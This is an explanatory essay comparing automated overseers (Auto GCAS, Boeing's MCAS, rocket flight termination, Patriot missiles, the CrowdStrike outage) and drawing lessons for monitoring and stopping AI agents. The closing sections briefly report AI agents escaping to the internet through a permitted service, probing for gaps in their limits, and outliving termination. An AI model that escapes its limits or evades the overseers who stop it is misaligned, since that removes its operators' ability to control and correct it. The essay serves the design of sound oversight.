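Pilots often dive towards the ground on purpose, so a dive alone isn't a reason to intervene. The third step lets the system wait until the aircraft is about to lose its last chance to pull out.

How long it can wait depends on how hard it can pull. At the bottom of a pull-up, the radius of the curve is:

radius = *v*² / ((*n* − 1)*g*)

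Here *v* is the speed, *n* is the pull as a multiple of gravity and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At the same speed, a 5 g pull needs a quarter of the room of a 2 g pull. This is a problem for light aircraft, whose certified autopilots generally pull less than 2 g, because a gentler system has to start earlier, when the pilot may still have everything under control. However, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, report early flight tests suggesting that less force may be enough if the system can choose between several escape paths.

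A stronger intervention can therefore interfere less, because it can start later. Similarly, an overseer of AI agents can gather more evidence before acting if its stops take effect in one second rather than 35.

But Auto GCAS also has a predictable problem to solve, because an aircraft's motion over the next few seconds follows known physics and the terrain doesn't move. Avoiding other aircraft is harder. AFRL has a version that also prevents mid-air collisions, but it needs each aircraft to share its location, speed and altitude, and AFRL lacked a suitable data link when it described the project. An AI agent's next action is harder still to predict, so an overseer may not know when it has reached the last moment to intervene.

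### Why preventing collisions comes third

Skoog lists three design requirements in order of priority:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not impede the pilot's mission.
3. Prevent collisions.

The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS introduction* explains that the system's purpose comes last because pilots turn off a system that constantly interferes, and it then protects nobody. Unnecessary recoveries can also distract or disorient a pilot who was flying safely.

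The first requirement is that the system act only when doing so is reasonably certain not to make matters worse. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) breaks this down: a recovery must not injure the pilot, damage the aircraft or lead to uncontrollable flight, and it must allow the pilot to intervene. If the system's data looks unreliable, these priorities favour leaving the aircraft alone, which is a form of failing open. This makes sense because the pilot is usually alert, and a needless 5 g climb could cause an accident if another aircraft were flying just above.

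LeClair and colleagues class a recovery that starts too early as a nuisance if the pilot can wait for it to end, and as unsafe if the pilot must step in quickly to avoid an accident. Designers have to treat an unsafe activation as a serious failure. A wrongful stop of an AI agent can likewise be a nuisance or unsafe, depending on whether somebody has to step in at once.

To keep nuisance activations rare, the designers measured danger in time instead of height. An aircraft at 600 feet has six seconds before it hits level ground if it is descending at 100 feet per second, but only one second if it is descending at 600 feet per second. A fixed height limit would trigger too early for the slower descent or too late for the faster one.

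To learn what counted as too early, the designers also asked test pilots to fly towards terrain in various conditions and pull up at their own comfort threshold. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. Lyons and colleagues call the resulting margin a "nuisance budget". It runs from the earliest recovery pilots would accept to the last moment the aircraft's hardest pull-up would still clear the ground.

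The system's own errors have to fit within this budget. Suppose the budget is two seconds, and errors in the aircraft's position, the terrain map and the autopilot could together use up one second. The system can start its recovery a second early without annoying the pilots. If the errors could use up three seconds, it must either start early enough to annoy them or fail to prevent some collisions. Under the order of priorities, it should do the latter. Skoog's flight tests therefore measured how much each of the three sources contributed to the total error.

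The test flights moved closer to the ground in stages. On the first runs, the crew had at least four seconds to react if the automatic recovery failed to start. The testers then reduced this to three, two and finally 1.5 seconds, stopping sooner if the crew became uncomfortable. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* reports that the project carried out more than 2,000 automatic recoveries. Engineers later adjusted the predictions and height margins to protect against more collisions while causing fewer nuisance activations.

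### The pilot's override and the system's record

A pilot can turn Auto GCAS off before or during a flight and, according to Airforce Technology, can stop a recovery at any time. Two arrows on the pilot's display move towards each other as a recovery approaches, so an alert pilot can see it coming and pull up first.

The override protects the pilot from a faulty recovery, but it allows a disoriented pilot to cancel a correct one. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, reports that an early test team insisted that pilots have final authority, so it let them override the system in every case. Extensive testing and discussions with other test pilots then changed the team's attitude.

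Waiting until the last moment makes this dilemma less common. Many alert pilots fly within ten seconds of hitting the ground, but few intend to come within one or two. Most aircraft that trigger a recovery this late are therefore likely to need it, so the system can have few false alarms without judging the pilot's state of mind.

Air Combat Command, which oversees the Air Force's fighters, describes one such case. A student pilot lost consciousness during training, and his F-16 dived until it was less than four seconds from hitting the ground. The aircraft then rolled upright, pulled into a 5 g climb and levelled off. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, couldn't tell at first whether the student had woken up or the system had acted. He found out after the flight from the recording of the student's display.

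AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page, credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. It also estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from ground collisions. Lyons and colleagues describe 98% as a design figure based on past accidents, so it isn't a measured success rate. AFRL gives no matching count of unnecessary recoveries, which makes the system's benefits easier to assess than its drawbacks.

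Pilots resisted the technology at first, but Skoog, quoted in AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot*, recalls that their opinion reversed completely within weeks of its introduction. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that avoiding false alarms did the most to earn their trust. Too much trust is also dangerous, because pilots who believe the system will always step in may fly more aggressively, and the arrows make it easier to judge how close to the ground they can go. A company could make the same mistake by giving its agents riskier permissions because an overseer is watching them.

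### What MCAS was for

Aviation Today (September 2018) discussed whether airliners should have a system like Auto GCAS, and reported that Boeing's philosophy was for pilots to remain in full control when pulling up to avoid the ground. But Boeing's newest airliner already had MCAS, which could push the nose down without pilot input.

The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, and Boeing mounted them higher and farther forward. According to the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), this made the control column feel lighter than the rules allow in some unusual conditions, such as near a stall. In a stall, the wings lose lift because the angle at which they meet the air, called the angle of attack, is too steep.

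Boeing added MCAS to correct the feel of the control column. When the angle of attack was high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The pilot then had to pull harder to keep the nose up. MCAS worked only when the autopilot was off and the flaps (panels that extend from the wings for take-off and landing) were up. It could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, which took about nine seconds.

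MCAS was a handling function, not an automated overseer. It did not check the pilots' decisions, and preventing accidents was not why Boeing let it act without their permission. It is still a useful case because an automated overseer, like MCAS, can act on something important without permission, its trigger can be wrong, and its designers may rely on people to correct its mistakes.

### Lion Air flight 610

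On October 28, 2018, mechanics replaced a faulty left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The new sensor's readings were wrong by 21 degrees, but nobody noticed. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, describes what happened on the next two flights.

On the first flight, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew used two cutout switches to disconnect the motor that moves the stabilizer and reached Jakarta safely. They reported some of the faults, but didn't mention that they had used the switches or that the stall warning had been active throughout the flight. The people who made the next decision lacked facts that others had, as happened with OpenAI's early warnings.

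The aircraft took off again the next morning as flight 610, with 189 people on board. The events up to 6:22 come from KNKT, and the time when MCAS began pushing the nose down again comes from Business Insider.

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:20:16 | During the take-off run, the two angle-of-attack sensors differ by about 21 degrees |
| 6:20:35 | The captain's control column starts shaking to warn of a stall |
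| 6:20:44 | The first officer tells the captain that the airspeed readings disagree |
| 6:21:12 | The first officer tells him that the altitude readings disagree |
| 6:22:33 | The flaps finish retracting, and the automatic system pushes the nose down for about 10 seconds |
| 6:22:44 | The crew use the trim switches to raise the nose for five seconds |
| 6:22:45 | The aircraft descends at up to 3,570 feet per minute and loses about 600 feet |
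| 6:25:27 | MCAS begins pushing the nose down again |
| About 6:32 | The aircraft hits the sea |

The captain had asked at 6:22:41 for the flaps to be extended again. This probably explains why MCAS, which works only with the flaps up, stopped for a while.

After MCAS resumed, the captain countered it more than 20 times, according to *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (Anchorage Daily News, 2019). He then handed control to the first officer, who couldn't keep the nose up. Fortune (2018) reports that the aircraft had remained stable until then, but lost about 5,000 feet in roughly 20 seconds during the final dive.

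More than nine minutes passed between the first automatic push and the crash. The pilots could have stopped MCAS in a few seconds with the cutout switches, but they didn't know what was happening. Boeing's flight manual and the pilots' training said nothing about MCAS. The aircraft also had no working alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors, because that alert functioned only with an optional display that the airline hadn't chosen. Instead, the crew received several other warnings and started the checklist for unreliable airspeed.

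KNKT also criticised the crew. Anchorage Daily News reports that the first officer was unfamiliar with some procedures and didn't follow a checklist that could have stopped MCAS. The two pilots failed to coordinate their responses. Better flying might have saved the aircraft, but the earlier crew's success doesn't show that most crews would have coped.

### Why the override didn't protect the pilots

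The pilots could stop MCAS at any moment by pressing the trim switches on their control wheels. But releasing the switches reset MCAS, and if the faulty sensor still indicated a high angle of attack, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

Each new push moved the stabilizer by a further amount, whatever position it was already in. If MCAS moves it down by *m* and the pilot moves it back by *r*, then after *k* rounds:

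total nose-down movement = *k*(*m* − *r*)

In the first round on flight 610, MCAS moved the stabilizer setting from 6.1 to 3.8 units, and the pilots brought it back to 4.7, a net loss of 1.4 units. Four rounds like this would have lowered the setting to 0.5. The captain prevented such a build-up for several minutes by correcting more strongly, but he had to keep doing so, and MCAS could repeat its push indefinitely.

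Pilots normally raise the nose by pulling the control column, which moves the elevator, a hinged panel on the stabilizer. The FAA found that repeated MCAS commands could move the stabilizer so far that the elevator alone could no longer compensate. Limiting how far each command could move the stabilizer was therefore not enough, because nothing limited the total movement.

After the crash, the FAA concluded that an average crew could cope, because the previous crew had done so without knowing about MCAS. On November 7 it ordered airlines to use a revised emergency procedure, but this did not make the override reliable enough to prevent a second crash. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after another faulty angle-of-attack reading, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA's later review found that neither crew had been able to manage the stabilizer and the many warnings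 at the same time.

*Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (The Jakarta Post, 2019) reports KNKT's finding that MCAS was approved based on incorrect assumptions. KNKT examined Boeing's assumptions about how quickly pilots would recognise a fault and react to it. Such assumptions are easy to get wrong if the people testing a response know which fault to expect.

The table compares Auto GCAS with MCAS as Boeing first designed it:

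| | Auto GCAS | Original MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The aircraft's predicted path and a terrain map, with checks on the data | One angle-of-attack sensor |
| Limits | One short recovery, after which the pilot regains control | Up to 2.5 degrees per push, with no limit on the total |
| Override | The pilot can stop a recovery or turn the system off | Trim switches stop it temporarily; cutout switches disable it |
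| What pilots knew | Training and a display showed them when it would act | The manual and training didn't mention it |
| Testing | Pilots helped set the trigger, and the system flew over 2,000 test recoveries | Its approval relied on incorrect assumptions |

A single MCAS push was much gentler than a 5 g Auto GCAS recovery. Designers therefore need to consider how often a system can repeat an intervention, as well as the intervention's size, when judging how dangerous it is.

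### How Boeing and the FAA changed MCAS

The FAA kept the 737 MAX grounded for more than 20 months. Boeing made three main changes to MCAS during that time:

- MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. The faulty sensor on flight 610 was wrong by nearly four times that amount.
- It can act only once each time the angle of attack becomes high. Using the trim switches pauses it but no longer resets it, and the total movement can't exceed the limit for one activation.
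- It stops moving the stabilizer while the pilots still have enough elevator movement to control the aircraft with the column alone.

The first change makes false activations much rarer, but it also makes MCAS unavailable more often. Suppose each sensor gives a badly wrong reading on one flight in 100,000. With a single sensor, MCAS could act wrongly that often. With two independent sensors, both would have to be wrong on the same flight, which would happen about once in 10 billion flights. But a fault in either sensor would switch MCAS off, which would happen on about two flights in 100,000.

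Losing MCAS is acceptable because the aircraft is safe to fly without it. The FAA and Boeing tested how the 737 MAX behaves in a stall and found that it met the requirements with or without MCAS. The larger risk is that both sensors could fail for the same reason, such as a mistake in the repair workshop. The FAA therefore required airlines to test both sensors on every aircraft before it returned to service, and the sensor's manufacturer added an independent check after repairs.

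Boeing also made the sensor-disagreement alert standard and revised or added eight emergency procedures, and the FAA required new training. But the FAA no longer accepted a design that depended on pilots carrying out a procedure quickly. Its review had found another possible failure in the flight control computers that was extremely unlikely but would have required the crew to respond quickly.

Boeing's solution was a monitor that compares the two flight control computers and blocks wrong commands to the stabilizer. Unlike MCAS, this monitor is an automated overseer. Its authority is limited to blocking the computers' stabilizer commands, and the pilots continue to fly the aircraft.

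## Systems allowed to destroy: rocket flight termination and Patriot missiles

Auto GCAS gives the aircraft back to its pilot after a few seconds, but nobody can undo the destruction of a rocket. Some rockets now carry computers that can order their destruction without human approval. The US Army's Patriot air defence system can also fire without approval, and in 2003 Patriot missiles destroyed two aircraft from their own side, killing three people. A rocket's computer only has to check the rocket's path against fixed limits, whereas a Patriot battery has to identify unknown objects.

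### How an onboard system destroys a rocket

A rocket that veers off course can endanger people on the ground. Traditionally, safety officers tracked it by radar and sent a radio command to end the flight if necessary. An autonomous flight safety system makes this decision on board. Simpson, in *Autonomous Flight Safety System*, describes NASA's version:

1. Before launch, the officials responsible for safety at the launch site set the rules for ending the flight.
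2. During the flight, duplicate sets of GPS and inertial sensors measure the rocket's position and motion.
3. Duplicate processors compare these measurements with the rules.
4. If the rocket breaks a rule, the system orders its destruction.

Inertial sensors measure acceleration without needing a radio signal, but their errors build up over time, and GPS corrects them. A system that the defence company ATK tested on a Minotaur 1 rocket used tracking data independent of the rocket's own instruments, according to SpaceNews. That independence matters because a faulty navigation instrument might send the rocket off course while indicating that it is on course.

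A rule can be simple to compute. Suppose a rocket is 20 kilometres up, climbing at 300 metres per second and moving sideways at 400 metres per second. If its engines stopped, and ignoring air resistance, it would hit the ground after:

time = (*u* + √(*u*² + 2*gh*)) / *g*

Here *u* is the climbing speed, *h* the height and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. The rocket would fall for about 101 seconds and land about 41 kilometres to the side. If people live beyond 40 kilometres, the system should already have acted. If the engines are pushing the rocket sideways at 2 g, each further second of thrust moves the landing point about two kilometres.

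Besides reaction time, NASA gives two reasons for automating the decision. The range needs less tracking and communications equipment, which lowers costs, and rockets can launch from places that have no such equipment. Mobility Engineering Technology's *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable* adds that a range used to take days to prepare and could handle at most two rockets at once. Automation therefore appeals to launch companies even when a person could react in time.

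### What the launch rules require

Under the US launch rules in Part 450, the standard for a flight safety system depends on how much harm a failure of the rocket could do. The measure is conditional expected casualties, the average number of casualties if that failure happens. According to FAA guidance in the Federal Register (2025), a company using flight termination to protect the public needs a "highly reliable" system if any reasonably foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.01 expected casualties outside controlled areas. A "reduced reliability" system is enough if the figure is between 0.001 and 0.01.

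A failure that would injure or kill one person for every 50 times it happened therefore calls for the stricter standard, even if it is very unlikely. The same principle would require a more reliable stop mechanism for an AI agent that can delete a live database than for one that drafts reports, even if both rarely misbehave.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety-critical system design, test, and documentation* requires that even systems held to the lower standard be designed so that no credible fault increases the risk to the public. An older part of the rules (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011) required an analysis predicting that the equipment would work at least 99.9% of the time, with 95% confidence. It also required engineers to look for single points of failure.

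To prove 99.9% reliability by testing alone, engineers would need about 3,000 successes in a row. Destroying that many rockets is impractical, so the rule let companies use a statistical model of the system instead. An AI company could run 3,000 practice stops, which would be much better evidence if they resembled real incidents. But neither method can show that the system's rules for when to act are right, because a system that works perfectly will still destroy a healthy rocket that crosses a wrongly set limit.

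### A late destruction and an unnecessary one

On April 20, 2023, SpaceX's Starship left its planned path during a test flight from Texas. An onboard system sent the command to destroy the rocket, but it broke up only after an "unexpected delay", according to a letter from the FAA (2023) to SpaceX. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, said the delay lasted nearly a minute, Fortune (2023) reported.

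*Termination shock* (O'Callaghan, 2023) quotes SpaceX's statement that all the detonators fired as expected, but at the time there was no official public account of why the rocket held together. Detection and decision had finished, and the known delay was in enforcement. A test that checked only whether the detonators fired would have passed. OpenAI's Control Room has a similar gap, because it can record a job as terminated while programs the job started are still running.

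SpaceX says it has since upgraded the system. The FAA (2023) closed its investigation with 63 corrective actions, including more analysis and testing of the flight safety system.

Rocket Lab had the opposite problem on May 25, 2017, when safety officials ended the first flight of its Electron rocket although nothing was wrong with the rocket. People made this decision rather than an autonomous system, but it shows how bad data can lead to an irreversible stop.

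A contractor had failed to turn on forward error correction, a setting that lets a receiver repair damaged data, so the ground equipment showed the rocket in the wrong position, according to the New Zealand business publication NBR (2017). Four minutes into the flight, when the rocket was 224 kilometres up, the equipment temporarily lost contact with it. SpaceNews reports that the officials followed standard procedure and ended the flight. They cut power to the engines, and the rocket broke up as it fell back into the atmosphere, according to the NZ Herald. Rocket Lab's chief executive, Peter Beck, blamed "an incorrect tick box" (Los Angeles Times, *Ground equipment problem marred Rocket Lab test flight in May, review says*, 2017).

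The procedure failed closed, meaning that the officials stopped the rocket when they lost their data. Unlike a fighter jet with Auto GCAS, Electron had no pilot on board to keep it safe, and without data the officials couldn't rule out that it was heading for people. Avoiding that risk justifies losing a test flight. The loss would be much greater with a crewed rocket, where one option is to let the onboard system only advise the crew.

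Rocket Lab's own equipment showed that the rocket was on course, so a second source of data could have prevented the mistake. But a company wants its flight to continue, and its instruments may share the fault that sends a rocket off course. Safety officials would need a rule, agreed before launch, for when they may rely on the company's data. An onboard system doesn't depend on a radio link to the ground, but somebody can still configure it incorrectly.

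### The Tornado

Patriot batteries track aircraft and missiles by radar and launch missiles to intercept them. Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on the system, describes two firing modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, a battery fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

The Army took the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army's guidance was not to use this mode, because Patriot would operate at lower altitudes, where objects are harder to tell apart. But ballistic missiles leave too little time for people to manage each interception, so the Army began using the mode against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. Its apparent success made the Army trust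 it more.

On March 22, 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew fired in self-defence and killed both airmen. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the British inquiry found several contributing causes.

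The computer recognised missiles partly by their flight path. Its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq might have, and were so broad that a Tornado coming in to land could meet them. The computer also checked for a reply from an IFF ("identification friend or foe") device, which allied aircraft carried to answer a coded radio signal. The Tornado's device had passed a check on the ground but did not reply, probably because its power supply had failed without triggering a cockpit warning. A simpler code might have identified the aircraft, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment.

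The crew had about one minute to decide. They could have used that time to consult other units, but their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they lacked a full picture of the aircraft in the area. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado, because its path was changing.

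Waiting would also have been dangerous if the object had been a missile, so the right choice depended on how often such alarms were true. The crew's training did little to help them judge this. They were taught to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the training focused on recognising threats rather than false alarms.

US investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). But the British inquiry found that those rules were not robust enough to prevent a crew from firing on a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified.

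### The F/A-18

After a Patriot missile destroyed the Tornado, commanders wanted each target checked again before firing. They kept Patriot batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so a battery could select a target without firing at it.

On April 2, a Patriot battery detected what looked like an Iraqi missile near Karbala in central Iraq. A command centre also took it for a missile, and so did a second battery seconds later. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes the military's finding that these reports made everyone "increasingly confident". They shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

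Accounts differ on how the launch happened. According to the military's summary, the command centre ordered it. Hawley says the officer in charge there ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare for a shot. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. Hawley also says that radar interference had produced the false track and no missile existed. The interceptor searched for its target and found the jet instead.

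If Hawley is right, the safeguard failed because the control that made a launcher ready also authorised it to fire. A carelessly designed system for supervising AI agents could have a similar flaw. For example, an engineer might lift an agent's pause to inspect its work and unintentionally release deletions that the pause had been holding back.

If the military's summary is right, people gave the order because several mistaken reports agreed. The second report seems to have reinforced the error instead of exposing it, which can also happen when two AI monitors share a weakness.

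### Why the human veto was weak

In both cases, someone could have prevented the launch, but Patriot's operators had little reason to doubt their equipment. The system displayed its classifications as icons on a screen, as MIT Technology Review describes, so an operator who saw a missile icon needed other information to question it.

Earlier tests had repeatedly shown that Patriot could misclassify objects, but the crews' training did not reflect this, according to Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. Training emphasised fixed routines over judgement, and the Army often placed inexperienced soldiers in key positions. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) adds that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of their skills in tracking aircraft had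 "atrophied".

Operators also spent most of their time waiting. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for a study of the shootings, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Official policy required "positive human control", but Hawley writes that nobody clearly defined it. Developers and commanders considered it met if somebody was sitting at the controls. Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. But the crew may still take the blame. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer in the F/A-18 case because he had not aborted the interceptor after launch. Hawley considered this unfair, and the military eventually decided not to discipline the officer.

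### Two mistakes in 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of those missiles caused damage. Coalition aircraft meanwhile flew about 41,000 missions.

Patriot's error rate looks low per flight but high per engagement. It shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or one in 20,500. But US batteries carried out only 11 engagements, so 18% were against friendly aircraft. The other nine were against real missiles. Reducing the friendly share to 1% with the same number of real missiles would have required no more than about one mistake in 450,000 flights.

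The board found that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack but not a war in which friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. The identification friend or foe (IFF) system had also "performed very poorly", as it had in many earlier exercises. The board recommended improving identification, sharing more information between air defence units and giving operators more control.

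Adding human control can also make a system too slow. After the second shooting, the Air Force required its own approval for every Patriot launch. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, so the rule's effect on missile defense was never tested. Despite his criticism of Patriot, Hawley thinks near-autonomous operation is necessary against many missiles at once, because operators would be overwhelmed.

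People also misidentify aircraft when no machine chooses the target. In March 2026, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three US F-15Es (Ryan, *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered*). Early statements blamed air defences, but a Kuwaiti fighter jet fired the missiles, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Israel National News' *American F-15s were shot down due to mistaken identification*. The US Navy shot down one of its own jets in December 2024, and *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) attributes the error partly to a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. A fair test of an automated system would therefore compare its mistakes with those of trained people who have the same information.

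### Is an AI agent more like a rocket or an unknown aircraft?

As with a rocket, an AI agent's operator knows whose it is and can set limits before it starts. An overseer can check whether the agent has spent more than $100 or contacted an unapproved server without guessing what the agent intends. Network equipment outside the agent's control can supply the data, much as an independent sensor tracks a rocket. OpenAI's agents crossed a boundary of this kind when they reached the internet in May 2026, and an overseer enforcing a rule could have stopped them whatever their reasons.

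But a rocket has one planned path, while agents are useful partly because they find their own way to complete a task, so tight limits may block legitimate work. Agents can also search for gaps in their limits, which a rocket doesn't do. OpenAI's agents got out through a service they were allowed to use.

Judging an agent's conduct can also be like identifying an aircraft, because most agents do nothing wrong and harmful actions may look the same as acceptable ones. In June, OpenAI's staff let suspicious activity continue because the agents were taking a hacking test. The PocketOS agent had a valid token, so an identity check would have passed it, just as IFF passes an aircraft that gives the correct answer. Broader criteria for suspicion would catch more such cases but also stop more harmless agents, just as Patriot's broad criteria matched a friendly Tornado.

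The Patriot comparison is too pessimistic in one respect. The crew that shot down the Tornado thought they had a minute to save their own lives, and they could act only by firing. Someone who suspects an AI agent can usually pause it and investigate, and a mistaken pause can be reversed. The comparison is closest when the overseer can only terminate or delete the agent, or when pausing it would cause serious damage.

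The answer therefore depends more on what the overseer has to decide than on the agent. Checking whether an agent has contacted an unapproved server is like checking a rocket's position, while judging whether it is stealing data is like identifying an aircraft. Companies can replace some of these judgments with simple checks by giving each agent a narrower task and a shorter list of permitted actions, though this takes more preparation and makes the agent less flexible. A good record of enforcing simple limits is not evidence that the same overseer can judge intentions. The Army made a similar mistake when it took an automatic mode designed for the edge of space and used it in crowded airspace.

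## Security software with the power to disable machines: the CrowdStrike outage

Endpoint security software runs on a company's laptops, desktops and servers, and can block a malicious program without waiting for a person. On July 19, 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's Falcon, one such product, crashed over 8.5 million Windows machines, according to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024). The update was only meant to collect information about a possible new kind of attack, so the outage did not result from blocking anything, whereas a Patriot battery does harm when it fires at the wrong target.

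### Why security software runs so deep in the machine

Falcon runs partly in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and hardware. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that running there lets Falcon detect when programs start and when they write, change or delete files. Falcon can also block a malicious program or file immediately. Its kernel driver loads early in the start-up process because some malware launches before ordinary programs do and could otherwise act before Falcon was monitoring the machine.

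Mistakes are more damaging in the kernel. If an ordinary program tries to read memory it shouldn't, Windows can close that program and carry on. The same mistake in the kernel can crash the whole machine. If the faulty software loads at start-up, the machine may crash again each time it restarts.

Security software's privileged position also attracts attackers, since anyone who took it over would gain its powers. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* concludes that attackers could not have used the July bug to gain higher privileges or run their own code remotely, and the company says that others have reviewed this analysis. The bug let the software read the wrong memory but not write to it. A different bug in the same place could have been far more useful to an attacker.

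### How a missing value crashed Windows

CrowdStrike updates Falcon in two ways. It releases new versions of the sensor, the program installed on each computer, and it sends out Rapid Response Content, files of patterns for the sensor to look for. These files let the company react to new attacks without changing the sensor's code. CrowdStrike's analysis traces the crash through four steps:

1. In February 2024, a new sensor version added a way to detect attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to communicate. Its definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values.
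2. The tests and the first patterns used a wildcard in the 21st field, which accepts anything. The sensor therefore never needed the missing value.
3. On July 19, a new pattern required a specific match in the 21st field. The program that checks new content assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values, so it approved the pattern.
4. The sensor tried to read the 21st value, went past the end of its list into other memory and crashed Windows.

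The sensor had no check that the value existed before reading it. CrowdStrike added one on July 25.

The company lists the trouble-free release of four earlier patterns of this type among its reasons for trusting the July update, but none of those patterns had used the broken part. Similarly, a hundred successful drills that each stop one AI agent don't show that the system can stop 700 at once.

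### What a staged rollout would have changed

CrowdStrike already released new sensor versions in stages, first to its own computers, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. These precautions didn't cover Rapid Response Content, so customers who stayed behind could still receive the faulty file straight away.

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). If 8.5 million machines crashed at an even rate over those 78 minutes, about 109,000 crashed every minute. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of them and waited for the results, about 85,000 would have crashed, and people would have had enough time to cancel the rest of the release.

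A staged release catches a fault only if the fault appears during an early stage. The sensor version with the missing value had passed through a staged release in February, and the fault had no effect for nearly five months. The July pattern would have been easier to catch, because it crashed a machine the next time Windows reported the kind of activity it was meant to detect.

Staging also delays protection. Suppose a new pattern goes to 1% of machines on Monday, 10% on Tuesday and all of them on Wednesday. If it detects an attack already spreading, 90% of machines go without it for two days. A company may reasonably shorten the stages in an emergency, but even ten minutes on a small group of test machines would probably have exposed the July fault.

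### Why recovery took days

By July 29, the number of Falcon's Windows sensors online was about 99% of what it had been before the update. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so recovery was nearly complete. But it had taken about 200 times as long as withdrawing the file.

Withdrawing the file protected only machines that hadn't yet received it. A crashed machine had to stay online long enough to download the corrected version, but some crashed again first. CrowdStrike recommended restarting them on a wired connection, which connects faster than Wi-Fi. If this failed, someone had to repair the machine by hand, and they might also need a recovery key if Windows's BitLocker feature had encrypted the disk.

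If a company had 10,000 crashed machines and each took 15 minutes to repair, the work would take 2,500 hours, or more than six working days for 50 technicians. CrowdStrike introduced automated repair techniques on July 22. The next day, it added the faulty file to Falcon's list of known bad files, which could recover some machines with a strong network connection.

CrowdStrike's recovery figures can make early progress look better than it was, because they include sensors on machines that never crashed. More than 97% of Windows sensors were online on July 24. If a quarter of the machines had crashed, for example, 97% would mean that 12% of those were still down five days after the outage.

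An overseer of AI agents could create a similar problem if its stop also cut off the means of undoing it. For example, it might block all network access to a group of servers, including the connection that engineers use to restore access. If the block was a mistake, engineers could have to go to the building to undo something that took a second to do.

### Does one overseer everywhere fail everywhere?

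The outage is a strong argument against running identical security software on every machine, but not every machine running Falcon crashed. Mac and Linux computers kept working, as did Windows machines that had older sensor versions or were offline for the whole 78 minutes. The machines that crashed all ran Windows and had an affected version of the sensor and the same new file.

A company could limit the damage from such failures by using two suppliers. Suppose each supplier has a 1% chance of releasing a disastrous update in a given year. With one supplier, the company has a 1% chance of losing all its machines. If it splits its machines evenly between two suppliers, and the suppliers' failures are independent, it has about a 2% chance of losing half and a 0.01% chance of losing all of them.

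The average loss is the same in both cases. Using two suppliers is worthwhile if the company can operate with half its machines, but does little if every order must pass through both halves. Staff must also maintain two products. Staged updates can prevent many of the same failures at lower cost, though they don't help if a fault stays hidden until it appears on every machine at once.

Limiting what Falcon was allowed to block wouldn't have prevented the outage, because the fault was in how it read information. Least privilege therefore has to cover where a monitor runs as well as which actions it may take. A monitor with no permission to stop an agent can still stop it if the monitor crashes the machine the agent runs on.

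### What CrowdStrike and Microsoft changed

CrowdStrike now sends new patterns to a small test group and then to successively larger groups. It gathers data after each stage and can reverse the update if it finds a problem. Customers can also choose when and where to install the patterns.

The stages are meant to catch sudden increases in false alarms as well as crashes. A pattern that mistook a common accounting program for malware could shut that program down at thousands of companies without crashing Windows.

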